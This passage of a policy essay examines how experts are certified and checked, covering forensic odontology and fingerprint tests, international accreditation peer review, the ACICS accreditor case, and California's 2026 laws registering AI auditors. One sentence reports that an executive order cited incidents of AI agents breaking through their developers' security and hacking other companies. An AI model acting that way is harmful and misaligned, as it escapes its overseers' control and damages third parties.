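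Whittaker and two colleagues had run a similar test with photographs in 1998. They sent 50 pictures of human bite marks to 109 people, including senior forensic dentists, ordinary dentists, dental students, police officers and social workers, and asked whether an adult or a child had made each mark. The experts did about as well as the others. But the researchers took the correct answers from the outcomes of court cases, and a court may have relied on a dentist's opinion. The pig experiment avoids this problem, though pig skin may not behave like a living person's.

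A group at the State University of New York at Buffalo used one set of teeth to make 23 bites in the skin of dead bodies, and no two of the marks measured the same. The group also compared the teeth of different people. The match rate was 1.46% in an ordinary sample of 410 people from New York State, but 42% among 110 people who had had orthodontic treatment. Braces make people's teeth more alike, which weakens testimony that a suspect's teeth are one in a million.

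These experiments varied in quality, and the board's submission also cites contrary findings, including a study of 50 young people after orthodontic treatment that found no two with identical front teeth. Even if every set of teeth were unique, examiners would still have to work from marks in skin, which stretches, swells and heals.

### Three reviews and the board's replies

Three panels of scientists from outside odontology have assessed the field. The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) reported that most forensic odontologists believed a bite mark could contain enough detail to identify a person, but that no scientific studies supported this belief.

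In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology went further, concluding in a passage quoted by the American Bar Association that bite-mark analysis was far from meeting scientific standards. The council said the evidence strongly suggested that examiners could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite, and could not identify the biter with reasonable accuracy. It thought bite-mark analysis was unlikely to become a valid method.

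The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, then reviewed the research. In *Bitemark Analysis*, Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2023) found no adequate support for the method's three premises: that everyone's front teeth are unique, that skin accurately records what makes them unique, and that examiners can capture and interpret what the skin has recorded. NIST (2022) had first published a draft, and made only minor changes in response to nine public comments.

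By then the odontology board had begun to limit what examiners could conclude. Until February 2016 its published decision tree let an examiner name "The Biter" or "The Probable Biter". At that month's annual meeting the members voted to remove it and adopted guidelines that no longer let an examiner identify the biter. The board's proposed new terms were "exclude", "cannot exclude" and "inconclusive". The members also elected Freeman president. Under him the board planned better proficiency tests and a compulsory second opinion from an examiner who did not know the first examiner's conclusion.

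These were real improvements, and outsiders did much to bring them about. But even an examiner who only "excludes" a person assumes that examiners can recognise a bite and that skin records it faithfully, and both assumptions are disputed.

In the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, odontologists accuse NIST of overemphasizing some evidence and omitting the rest. They argue that the known misidentifications date from the 1980s and 1990s and that nobody works to those standards any more. That defence covers the "one to a million" testimony against Chaney, but not Freeman and Pretty's examiners, who were using the board's current method and disagreed about its first step.

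They also ask how many bite-mark opinions were later confirmed by DNA or by tests for saliva, which suggests a way to settle the argument. DNA from saliva in a wound can often identify the biter independently of the dentist's opinion, so someone could collect every case with both a dentist's opinion and a DNA result and count how often the two agreed. This would settle the argument only if the defenders accepted the DNA results. The board's submission mentions a textbook discussion of a case in which DNA from the site matched the suspect, but the author still held that the suspect was not the biter. He may have been right, since DNA can reach skin in other ways. But DNA can't be used to test examiners if they may reject any result that disagrees with their opinion.

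### Fingerprint examiners and prints of known origin

Fingerprint examiners also compare patterns by eye, and for most of the twentieth century they too certified and vouched for one another. The International Association for Identification, which certifies fingerprint examiners, was one of the nine founding members of the forensic accreditor. In 2001, a juror who asked about accreditation would have heard much the same answer for both fields.

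The pressure to test fingerprint examiners came from a mistake in 2004, when the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Researchers from the FBI laboratory and a contractor then ran a large experiment, which Ulery and colleagues published in 2011 as *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*.

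The researchers assembled 744 pairs of fingerprints, each with one smudged print like those found at crime scenes and one clear print. They had collected the prints themselves, so they knew which pairs came from the same finger. Each of 169 examiners then judged about 100 pairs. When the prints came from different fingers, examiners wrongly declared a match in about 0.1% of comparisons, and five examiners made all of these errors. When the prints came from the same finger, examiners wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time, and 85% of examiners did so at least once.

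A second examiner judging the same pair independently would have caught every false match in the study. A second fingerprint examiner who agrees with the first therefore adds evidence, unlike the follower of Goldman's guru.

The examiners were volunteers who knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful. A later study by the police in Miami-Dade, Florida, found a much higher rate of false matches, though some of the errors may have been clerical. The President's science advisers reviewed both studies in 2016. Allowing for chance, they estimated that the rate of false matches could be as high as one in 306 on the FBI's figures and one in 18 on Miami-Dade's. They still judged the method scientifically valid, and said courts should tell jurors about the error rates. The tests disproved claims that fingerprint examiners were infallible, but also provided much better evidence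 that they could do the job.

### Why a known answer can break the circle

A known-answer test lets outsiders check a profession whose members approve one another. The tester knows the right answer from how the case was made, for example by taking both prints from one finger or pressing a particular set of teeth into a pig, and doesn't need to be a good examiner to know it. The examiner gives an opinion without knowing the answer, and outsiders can then compare the opinion with the answer.

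The tester knows what the examiner should have said in every case, so she is better placed to judge than the layman Socrates overlooked, who could only count how many patients recovered.

The FBI's involvement also shows why it matters less who runs such a test. The FBI had an interest in fingerprint examiners doing well, but it could not change which finger had left a print. A tester with a stake in the results could still make the cases too easy or leave out the examiners who did badly. If the tester publishes the cases and the full results, outsiders can check for both, which is far easier than checking whether a board of odontologists had good judgement in 1976.

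Someone planning a test like this has several things to get right.

- As with the planted applicants for a surgeon's certificate, the cases have to be as hard as real ones. Distinguishing a human bite from a dog's might be easy for everybody.
- There must be enough of them. An examiner who makes no errors in 30 cases could still have a true error rate of about 10%, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.
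- Cases where the right answer is "no match" matter as much as the others, because an examiner who always finds a match would otherwise get a perfect score.
- Ideally the examiners should not know which cases are tests.
- Untrained people should take the test too. If they do as well as the experts, as in the pig experiment, the training or the certificate has added nothing that the test can measure.

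Outsiders cannot use a known-answer test to judge experts in fields where no one can construct a case with a certain answer. In psychoanalysis, for example, nobody can create a patient with a known unconscious conflict. A result also applies only to the skill tested. An odontologist who fails on bite marks may be excellent at identifying bodies from dental records, which could have its own known-answer test. The same method could in principle test people who audit AI systems, if somebody planted a fault for them to find.

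### Bite marks in court

American courts have been slow to act on this. Texas courts had admitted bite-mark comparison since 1954, when the evidence was a bite in a piece of cheese. Michael Bowers, a forensic dentist who has criticised the method, argued in 2006 that such precedents had replaced tests of reliability. The Foundation had complained in the 1970s that judges asked whether other courts had admitted a witness, and judges were now in effect asking the same about the method.

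The Texas commission examined the method after Chaney's lawyers complained, and in 2016 it recommended that courts not admit bite-mark comparison in criminal cases until there were clear, tested criteria and proper proficiency tests. It also noted that Texas law already excluded forensic analysis by any laboratory or other body without accreditation. No accreditor that Texas recognised accredited bite-mark comparison, and the odontology board's own accreditation as a certifier did not meet the requirement. On a strict reading, the evidence should never have been admitted under that law, and the commission suspected that most judges didn't know this.

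Texas courts have followed the recommendation. In 2024 the American Bar Association described Texas as still the only US jurisdiction that barred bite-mark evidence. Elsewhere each judge decides whether to admit it, and a defendant has to persuade a judge who is not an expert in the field that the certified expert cannot do what he claims. In March 2026 the website of the American Board of Forensic Odontology still offered lawyers a free service for finding certified experts, including experts in bite-mark analysis.

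## Who accredits the accreditors

Forensic scientists set up an accreditor for their own certifying boards, which raises the question of who checks that accreditor. In many other industries, a national accreditation body assesses laboratories, inspectors and certifiers against an international standard, and accreditation bodies from other countries assess the national body.

### From one certificate to the top

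TRECCERT, a company that certifies professionals in information security and related fields, offers a certificate for people who audit how organisations manage their AI systems. A firm considering hiring a certificate holder could use the details in TRECCERT's accreditation announcement to trace the certificate back to TRECCERT's accreditor and any body above it.

1. TRECCERT examined the auditor online, with remote supervision, and issued the certificate.
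2. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited TRECCERT's programme. ANAB is a subsidiary of the American National Standards Institute, a private organisation.
3. Accreditation bodies abroad accept ANAB's decisions because it has signed an international arrangement, which Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) now runs.
4. To stay in the arrangement, ANAB must let the other signatories inspect it. There is no body above them.

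Assessors at each level work from standards published by two international bodies, ISO and the IEC. European Cooperation for Accreditation's *MLA Report 2024* (2025) lists which standard applies to which kind of organisation. These four matter most here:

- ISO/IEC 17024, for bodies that certify people, requires an examination based on an analysis of the job, impartial decisions and periodic recertification.
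- ISO/IEC 17021-1, for bodies that certify management systems (an organisation's procedures for controlling quality or safety, for example), requires competent, impartial auditors who keep returning after the first audit.
- ISO/IEC 17025, for testing and calibration laboratories, requires competent staff, methods that the laboratory has checked, and measurements traceable to recognised references.
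- ISO/IEC 17011, for accreditation bodies, requires competent assessors, independence from the businesses they accredit, and procedures for suspending or withdrawing an accreditation.

TRECCERT says that ANAB has independently examined every aspect of how it designs, assesses and awards the certificate. That is useful to the hiring firm, because a careless certifier would probably have trouble producing a sound job analysis and a secure examination. But the firm wants to know whether certificate holders audit well, and TRECCERT's list of what ANAB checks doesn't include that. The closest item is a requirement for continuing surveillance and recertification, which TRECCERT carries out itself. The programme was also the first of its kind to get such an accreditation, so ANAB had no record from a similar programme to compare it with.

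### Global Accreditation Cooperation

Until the end of 2025, two international bodies were at the top of this system. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, took over from both on 1 January 2026. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (Global ACI, 2026) describes a single arrangement covering everything the two earlier arrangements did. Existing accreditations stayed valid, and the six regional groups, covering Europe, the Asia-Pacific, the Americas, the Arab countries, Africa and southern Africa, continued their work.

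Global ACI says the change will make the system simpler and easier to trust. It probably is simpler, since a regulator now has one arrangement to refer to. But the merger put nobody above the accreditation bodies. Global ACI says confidence still comes from peer evaluation, in which these bodies inspect one another.

### How peer evaluation works

IAF/ILAC (2025) set out the procedure that the regional groups must follow. An evaluation goes roughly like this:

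1. An accreditation body applies to its regional group and lists the kinds of accreditation it wants the others to recognise. It must already have handled at least one case of each kind.
2. A committee of the group picks a team from a register of evaluators, who are normally staff of other accreditation bodies. Nobody can join who has worked for the applicant or advised it in the past three years.
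3. The applicant assesses itself in writing and hands over its documents at least three months before the visit.
4. The team spends about a week on the visit. It reads files to see, among other things, whether the applicant sent assessors who understood the work of the laboratory they were assessing. Evaluators also go along to watch the applicant's assessors at work, which the rules call witnessing.
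5. The team presents its findings at a closing meeting. The applicant must explain what caused each fault, correct it and supply evidence.
6. Independent reviewers summarise the case, and the group's members vote on it without the evaluators or anyone from the applicant.
7. The group repeats the evaluation every four years, and most of the new team must not have served on the previous one.

The regional groups have their own voting rules. In APAC, the Asia-Pacific group, each full member has one vote (APAC, 2025). Three-quarters of the signatories must take part, and three-quarters of those voting yes or no must be in favour. The evaluated body's delegates can answer questions but then leave the room.

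The regional groups also inspect each other, using teams from other regions. IAF's *Peer Evaluation Activities* lists the Asia-Pacific group as due for re-evaluation in June 2025 and the European group in July 2026. The groups at the top of the system therefore evaluate each other, as the accreditors in the first section did.

But there are reasons to trust it more than two friends vouching for each other. Signatories accept one another's accreditations as equivalent, so if a lax body joins, reports from the laboratories it accredits enter the other signatories' markets. A Polish accreditor therefore has some reason to care whether the Portuguese one does its job. An evaluator from another country also has a different employer and different habits, and could notice a mistake that the applicant's staff no longer see. Goldman made this kind of independence a condition for a second opinion to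 count.

On the other hand, evaluators have the same reason to be lenient as the accounting firms that reviewed each other. The applicant also lists the assessments that the team may watch, although the team leader sets the criteria for the list and the team chooses from it. Assessors presumably work more carefully when they know that foreign evaluators are watching. The procedure also does not include a test of whether the applicant would fail a laboratory that the team knows to be incompetent.

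### One suspension in five years

European Cooperation for Accreditation reports that European evaluators carried out 75 peer evaluations from 2020 to 2024. In those five years the group suspended one member, the Ukrainian body. ILAC's *Signatory Status of NAAU, Ukraine Suspended* dates the suspension to March 2021 and limits it to the accreditation of inspection bodies. Other regions have suspended members too, including a Nepalese body in January 2023 and Guatemala's in March 2023. The Guatemalan body was reinstated about eleven weeks later.

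Accreditation bodies seem to be much stricter with the organisations below them than with each other. The United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, fully suspended 19 organisations between April and June 2026 and withdrew accreditation from three more, according to its *Sanctions* page. UKAS oversees far more organisations than the European group has members, but its suspension rate is almost certainly much higher too. The European group had one suspension among 44 signatories in five years, or about one a year for every 220 members. If that quarter was typical, UKAS suspends about 76 organisations a year, and it would need almost 17,000 accredited organisations to have a rate that low. The whole European group counted only about 35,000 accreditations in 2024.

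This doesn't prove that the peers are lenient. National accreditation bodies are few and usually well established, and a small private laboratory may be more likely to fail. The procedure also aims to correct faults before anyone votes. European teams reported 133 failures to meet requirements in 2024, about eight per evaluation. The Asia-Pacific council cannot approve a member until the evaluators are satisfied that it has dealt with every failure they found. If the council cannot accept the corrections, it can suspend the member, and it must expel the member if the faults remain after six months.

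Suspensions and expulsions do not always reflect bad work. ANAB publishes a list of the management-system certifiers it has suspended, with reasons. Of the seven suspensions dated from October 2022 to October 2025, ANAB describes six as voluntary and one as financial. The European group expelled Jordan's accreditation body in November 2024 under its rules on membership fees.

The IAF and ILAC rules make the evaluation reports confidential, so outsiders are less able to judge how strict the peers are. An accreditation body may ask for permission to show its own report to particular people, who must also keep it confidential. European accreditation bodies are encouraged to invite their national authorities to observe, and the European Commission attends the meetings where decisions are made. These observers know more than the public does, but they see only the process, not a record of how often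 the accreditors were right.

### Where a calibration chain ends

Calibration laboratories belong to the same system, but the chain behind a measurement has an end, unlike the chain behind a certificate. A shopkeeper checks her scale with a test weight. A calibration laboratory checked that weight against a more accurate one, which a national measurement institute had checked.

Until 2019, the last step was a metal cylinder kept near Paris, whose mass was one kilogram by definition. Scientists now define the kilogram by a fixed value of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. A national institute can use this definition to produce a kilogram in its own laboratory without another institute's approval.

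An institute can still make a mistake in the experiment, so the institutes also measure the same objects and compare their results. When they first compared kilograms made under the new definition, the results differed by more than the stated uncertainties could readily explain, and the institutes agreed to use a consensus value for the time being. Agreement among experts therefore matters in measurement too, but the institutes could measure how much they disagreed and knew what kind of experiment would reduce the disagreement.

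Competence has no unit of measurement, so if two evaluators disagree about whether a certifier's auditors are good enough, they can only go back to the wording of the standard and to how other evaluators read it. The European group had 191 authorised evaluators, including trainees, at the end of 2024, and it runs refresher courses and meetings to make their work more consistent. As with the emergency physicians who learned to mark oral examinations together, this can lead evaluators to agree more often without making their judgments more accurate.

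Accreditors of laboratories have better evidence, from proficiency testing, in which a provider sends laboratories samples to analyse and compares the answers. If the provider knows the right answer, for example because it prepared a water sample with a known amount of lead, this is a known-answer test. Such a test can reveal that a laboratory reports the wrong amount of lead even though it passed an inspection of its files. ISO/IEC 17043 covers proficiency testing providers, and European accreditation bodies accredited 238 of them in 2024. An accreditor of people who audit management systems would have to invent an equivalent test.

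### A college accreditor and its colleges

In the United States, the Department of Education decides which college accreditors to recognise. Students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges accredited by a recognised agency. The department reviews each agency at least every five years. Its staff study the agency's evidence, an advisory committee holds a public meeting, and a senior official decides whether to recognise it. The agency can appeal to the Secretary of Education and then go to court.

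The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) dated from 1912 and had held this recognition since 1956. It accredited mostly for-profit colleges. It once accredited more than 240 institutions, which in 2015 enrolled more than 600,000 students and received $4.76 billion in federal aid, according to infonews.ca's *Accreditor of for-profit colleges loses federal recognition*. These included Corinthian and ITT Tech, large chains that closed in the mid-2010s after federal investigations and fines tied to deceiving students. Several well-known ACICS colleges had misled students about how many graduates found jobs.

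As in peer evaluation, most of the accreditor's leaders worked in the industry they oversaw. Truth in Advertising's *Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* reports a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that two-thirds of the ACICS commissioners, who made the final decisions, had worked as executives at for-profit schools while sitting on the council.

The department had also had a chance to notice ACICS's problems. In 2011 it continued ACICS's recognition but asked for a report on 14 requirements, and in 2013 it accepted the report as proof of full compliance. Department staff did not conclude that ACICS failed 21 requirements until it applied for renewal in 2016. They found that in many cases ACICS had known of misconduct at its colleges but had not properly dealt with it or reported it. The advisory committee voted 10 to 3 to end recognition, and Secretary John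 King did so that December.

### Restored, then removed again

ACICS sued within days. In March 2018 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law by ignoring evidence that ACICS had submitted, including material on how it checked colleges' job-placement figures. The department's inspector general later agreed. *The Department's Recognition of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2021) found that officials had gone ahead after staff warned them there was not enough time to read everything.

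King's successor, Betsy DeVos, restored the recognition in April 2018 while the department reconsidered. Staff had been reviewing a separate new application from ACICS, and their draft analysis found that it fell short of nearly 60 regulations, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Education Dept. Report Says No to a For-Profit Accreditor*. The department dropped that application because ACICS had its old recognition back. The reconsideration went to a senior official, without a review by the accreditation staff or the advisory committee. She advised that ACICS met 19 of the 21 requirements, and in November 2018 DeVos gave it a year to meet the other two.

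In February 2020, two reporters looked into Reagan National University, an ACICS-accredited college in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and could find no students, teachers or classrooms, according to USA Today's *This college was accredited by a DeVos-sanctioned group*. The college had given up its accreditation a few days before the article appeared. Nine days after publication, the department opened an inquiry, one of four reviews of ACICS that it eventually ran together.

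The reviews found twelve breaches of seven requirements. The U.S. Department of Education (2021) found that ACICS had collected too little information on its visits to colleges and had not monitored them well enough to identify problems. A senior official ended recognition again in June 2021, and the deputy secretary rejected the appeal on 19 August 2022. By then, the department counted 27 ACICS colleges with 3,800 students. ACICS (2022) announced that it would dissolve but still maintained that it had been in "substantial compliance" on any reasonable reading of the requirements.

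The most damaging evidence came from outside the accreditation process. The reporters needed no expertise in higher education to notice that Reagan National University had no students, but that was an easy case. Corinthian and ITT Tech had real campuses and real students, so a visitor might have seen nothing wrong. Catching them required comparing what the colleges promised with what happened to their students. That takes access to records, which government investigators had the power to demand, but not the skill to judge a lecture.

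### What a government at the top can settle

As the disputes over ACICS moved to higher levels of review, they had less to do with teaching. A student wants to know whether a college will teach her a trade. ACICS asked whether the college met its standards, and the department asked whether ACICS applied those standards and met the federal requirements. The judge considered whether the department had looked at all the evidence, and the inspector general considered whether the department had followed its own procedures. Each question was reasonable for the people asking it, but the judge could rule correctly without anyone knowing whether the colleges taught well.

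Even the department's part of the work depended heavily on individual judgement. The inspector general found that federal rules generally did not specify how much evidence an accreditor needed to show that it complied. The inspector general also examined six of the 21 decisions in the 2018 review and found that the evidence the official cited supported all six. Yet officials in 2016 had reached the opposite conclusion on the same requirements. New evidence accounted for part of the difference, but the rules also left room for officials to disagree.

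The department also depended on what the accreditors chose to send it. An earlier audit by the inspector general, published in 2018, warned that agencies could "cherry-pick" the supporting documents, according to AACRAO's *Education Department Watchdog Criticizes Oversight of Accreditors* (2018). *The Unwatched Watchdogs* (2019), from the think tank Center for American Progress, cited that audit and argued that the government shared the blame for weak accreditors. The inspector general recommended that more than one layer of experts review an accreditor wherever possible. That might make decisions more consistent, but extra reviewers who read the same hand-picked documents would also miss whatever the accreditor left out.

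The government did settle who had the final say. When the department ended ACICS's recognition for good, ACICS colleges had 18 months to find another accreditor or lose federal aid, even if ACICS disagreed. The department also notified state licensing boards and other accreditors, which had relied on that recognition. Clear authority of this kind is valuable because students and colleges could not have waited for everyone to agree. But it also spreads mistakes, since everyone who relied on the department's list trusted ACICS while the department wrongly trusted it.

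In Europe, by contrast, a 2008 regulation requires national authorities to accept reports and certificates from bodies accredited by any national accreditor that has passed the European group's peer evaluation. The European Commission has formally recognised the group as the system's operator and has an observer on the council that votes. European governments have legal authority over the accreditation bodies but rely on them to judge one another's competence.

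A government adds evidence when it uses powers that peer evaluators lack. It can publish its reasons, as it did with the ACICS decisions and the staff findings behind them, while the peer evaluators' reports are not open to everyone. It can also demand to see the work, as the PCAOB does with audit files. In June 2016, the month the advisory committee voted against ACICS, the department introduced public "accreditor dashboards", which show performance and outcome measures for the colleges each agency accredits.

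These figures let an outsider compare accreditors by how students at their colleges fare. ProPublica found that only 35% of students at ACICS colleges graduated, but colleges that enrol more students who are poor or already have jobs might have low graduation rates even if they teach well. To judge ACICS fairly, somebody would have to compare its colleges with others that enrol similar students.

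## Laws and schemes to accredit AI evaluators

New York's accountancy law gave a body of laymen the power to certify experts. California did much the same for AI evaluators on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, California is the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

California's Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) sets up a register that AI auditors must join. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", which are supposed to have shown particular expertise. Committee staff in the state Assembly, analysing an earlier version of SB 813, called them "effectively super-auditors". The Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's internal administration, runs both schemes. It must consult specialists, but neither law requires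 the officials who make the decisions to be auditors or AI experts.

### The register

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that a company needs in order to comply with California law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by sending the agency:

- its business name and contact details;
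- a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy or validity of its methods.

An auditor that makes no claims about its accuracy apparently has nothing to explain. The agency publishes the information and issues a registration number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. The agency must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state. Some customers will probably still take the number as a sign of quality, even though an applicant can get one without anyone testing its work.

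The law does more to control auditors' conduct. They may not audit a company if they have an interest in it that would be likely to impair their independence, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as one. They may not evaluate their own work, or assign to the audit anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final version lets them accept one as soon as the audit ends.

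Each audit report must describe what the auditor did not assess and any serious gaps in the evidence or access available. This would help outsiders, who could otherwise mistake a narrow audit for a thorough one. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company it audited.

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. An auditor can be removed from the register for any violation of the law, but must first get written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

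### How an auditor becomes a verification organization

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires an applicant for designation to submit its qualifications, information on how it meets the agency's criteria, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to check the application.

The agency writes the criteria, but it must at least consider whether the applicant does these four things:

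1. It assesses the risks of an AI system and identifies the metrics and methods behind the assessment.
2. It employs or engages people with enough technical expertise.
3. It identifies and manages conflicts of interest.
4. It stays independent of the company it is assessing, without depending on that company for its operations or management.

Under the third criterion, an organization may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.

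Two of the four criteria are about independence, one is about staff, and only the first is about the work itself. An applicant could try to satisfy the first criterion by describing its methods. The agency could instead read it as permission to give applicants a practical test, which the law neither prohibits nor requires.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and the law lists six things they have to take into account:

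- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organization's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The last of these matters more for AI evaluators than for most auditors, because a careless evaluator could let somebody steal a powerful model. Wrong verdicts are not on the list, so an organization that declared a dangerous system safe would be at risk only if the agency decided that it had broken a standard or that the mistake showed incompetence.

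Each designated organization must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes to its governance, funding and application details. It doesn't have to report how many systems it approved or whether any of them later caused harm. Unless the agency decides to collect that information, it will lack the most useful evidence about its first designations.

### Rival engineers in the working groups

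The agency has to decide what a competent AI evaluator knows and does before it can apply any criteria. SB 813 requires it to convene working groups to help identify standards and write the criteria. The groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, and the agency must report the groups' findings to the Legislature.

Including competitors is sensible, since an engineer from one company would notice if a criterion suited another's way of working. New York's Regents drew medical examiners from rival societies for a similar reason. But all the companies would benefit from lenient evaluators, and competition between them doesn't correct that. The safety experts are there partly to resist leniency, but many of those with the most experience of testing frontier models (the most capable ones) probably work for organizations that will apply for designation. Those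 experts are in the same position as the emergency physicians who set the passing score for a certificate they needed themselves.

No AI company has to hire a verification organization or have an audit. But under SB 813, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Lawyers writing on Mondaq think courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor. If so, companies would have a reason to get an audit anyway, and courts would be relying on the agency's choice of standards.

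### Credit for earlier audits and licensed accountants

Neither law grandfathers existing practitioners, and as yet there is no examination to excuse them from. But two provisions do something similar.

The first is credit for earlier audits. As far as practicable, the agency must let people reuse reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, provided they also satisfy SB 813. The Mondaq summary suggests that audits under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 might count, as might SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess how a service company protects its customers' data. Somebody would first have to compare the old audit with the new requirements and fill any gaps. A good SOC 2 report is little evidence that its author could discover that a model can help with a cyberattack. The credit is narrower than New York's waiver because it covers particular documents, not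 time in business. How generous it is will depend on what the agency accepts as similar.

The second concerns licensed accountants. They must register under AB 1405 like everyone else, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on audit reports and independence if they follow their profession's standards. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

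It is reasonable to rely on the accountants' rules about independence, which the profession has revised over many decades and several scandals. But the accountants' rules also replace a requirement that the people assigned to an audit together have any specialised expertise it needs. Accountants have only a general duty of competence. An accountant's licence is evidence of skill in accounting, and the accountancy board can judge whether he kept proper files, but the board has no obvious way to judge whether he understood the AI model.

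### When the rules take effect

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved up the agency's deadlines in California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. He cited recent incidents in which AI agents had broken through their developers' security and hacked other companies.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish application requirements, criteria and removal procedures for verification organizations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
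| Open the register of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered audits begins | 1 January 2029 | Not changed |

The order sets the register's deadline at 1 December 2027. For about 13 months after that, auditors will be able to register but may still legally work without registering. The Mondaq summary gives the deadline as 1 December in one place and 1 May in another.

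The order sets no date for designating the first verification organizations. Their first annual reports are due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so even if the agency publishes its criteria on 1 May 2027 and designates an organization immediately, the Legislature will not see a report before May 2028.

### The November recommendations

The order also told the agency to consult national experts on stronger measures, such as placing verification organizations inside the largest AI developers. Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies legal and technical systems for governing AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting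 director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who has advised the US AI Safety Institute.

They had a much stronger system in mind than the one in SB 813. The state would set baseline standards for developers and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organizations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

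CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports recommendations that California license AI evaluators and consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose their own. The state could revoke the licence of any evaluator that lacked independence or technical expertise.

Under SB 813 an auditor that loses its designation can still work as a registered auditor. Losing a licence would presumably end its work for the largest developers, so the state would have a much stronger sanction. But officials might hesitate to revoke a licence for anything short of fraud if few organizations could do the work. If there were only four, revoking one licence would remove a quarter of the country's capacity. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to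 audit every laboratory in depth (Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

None of this is law. The Legislature was due back on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had welcomed the report. Wiblin explains that a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses passed it as an urgency measure or the governor called a special session.

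### The objection that the field is too young

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had opposed AB 1405 in a letter of August 2025 (Business Software Alliance, 2025) and SB 813 in another letter a year later. The second letter's case is more serious because it deals with how the state would recognise a good evaluator.

The Business Software Alliance (2026) argues that California is certifying a profession before anyone has agreed how to practise it. Auditors' methods vary with the kind of system, the risk and the purpose of the assessment. If the state designates organizations now, it may favour whichever benchmarks and methods are available. The state had not yet decided which uses of AI needed an outside audit.

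The letter also lists what the bill did not require of an applicant:

- a minimum amount of experience in assessing AI;
- a record of successful work on comparable audits;
- accreditation under a recognised system;
- independent validation of its methods.

The bill also did not set criteria for deciding whether an applicant's proposed methods were technically sound. The letter warns that customers and courts will trust a designation anyway because it comes from the state. The Legislature passed SB 813 a few days later, and the final law has none of the four requirements. The agency could still add them when it writes its criteria.

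The association is right about what is missing, but its two complaints are hard to reconcile. If the field is too young to have settled methods, few applicants can have a long record of comparable audits. A strict experience requirement would then reserve the title for the few organizations that the leading AI companies have already chosen to work with. Those organizations may well be the best evaluators, but the companies would in effect have chosen the first group to hold the title.

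The letter recommends accreditation, but that would not settle whether an evaluator is competent either. Recognised accreditors judge whether a body follows a standard, and the letter notes that the standards for judging AI evaluators are still developing. Requiring independent validation of methods is a better idea because, unlike experience or accreditation, it could show that a new organization was competent or that an established one was not.

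The association would prefer that companies instead run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems. These practices are useful, and other fields have long relied on them. They involve no outside evaluator, so the question of who certifies the evaluator does not arise.

### The case for starting early

Supporters of the laws don't claim that evaluators' methods are mature. SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said companies would know that the people evaluating them understand the technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. His argument assumes that the designated evaluators will understand it, which is the point in dispute.

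*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, makes a better argument. California's earlier law on frontier AI lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the state checks their claims. The report argues that this produces evidence for better policy later, but that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system to make it work. Few people have relevant experience, as the report's list of thirteen authors shows. One works for Transluce, which OpenAI named as an assessor six days after the report came out, and another has since joined Anthropic.

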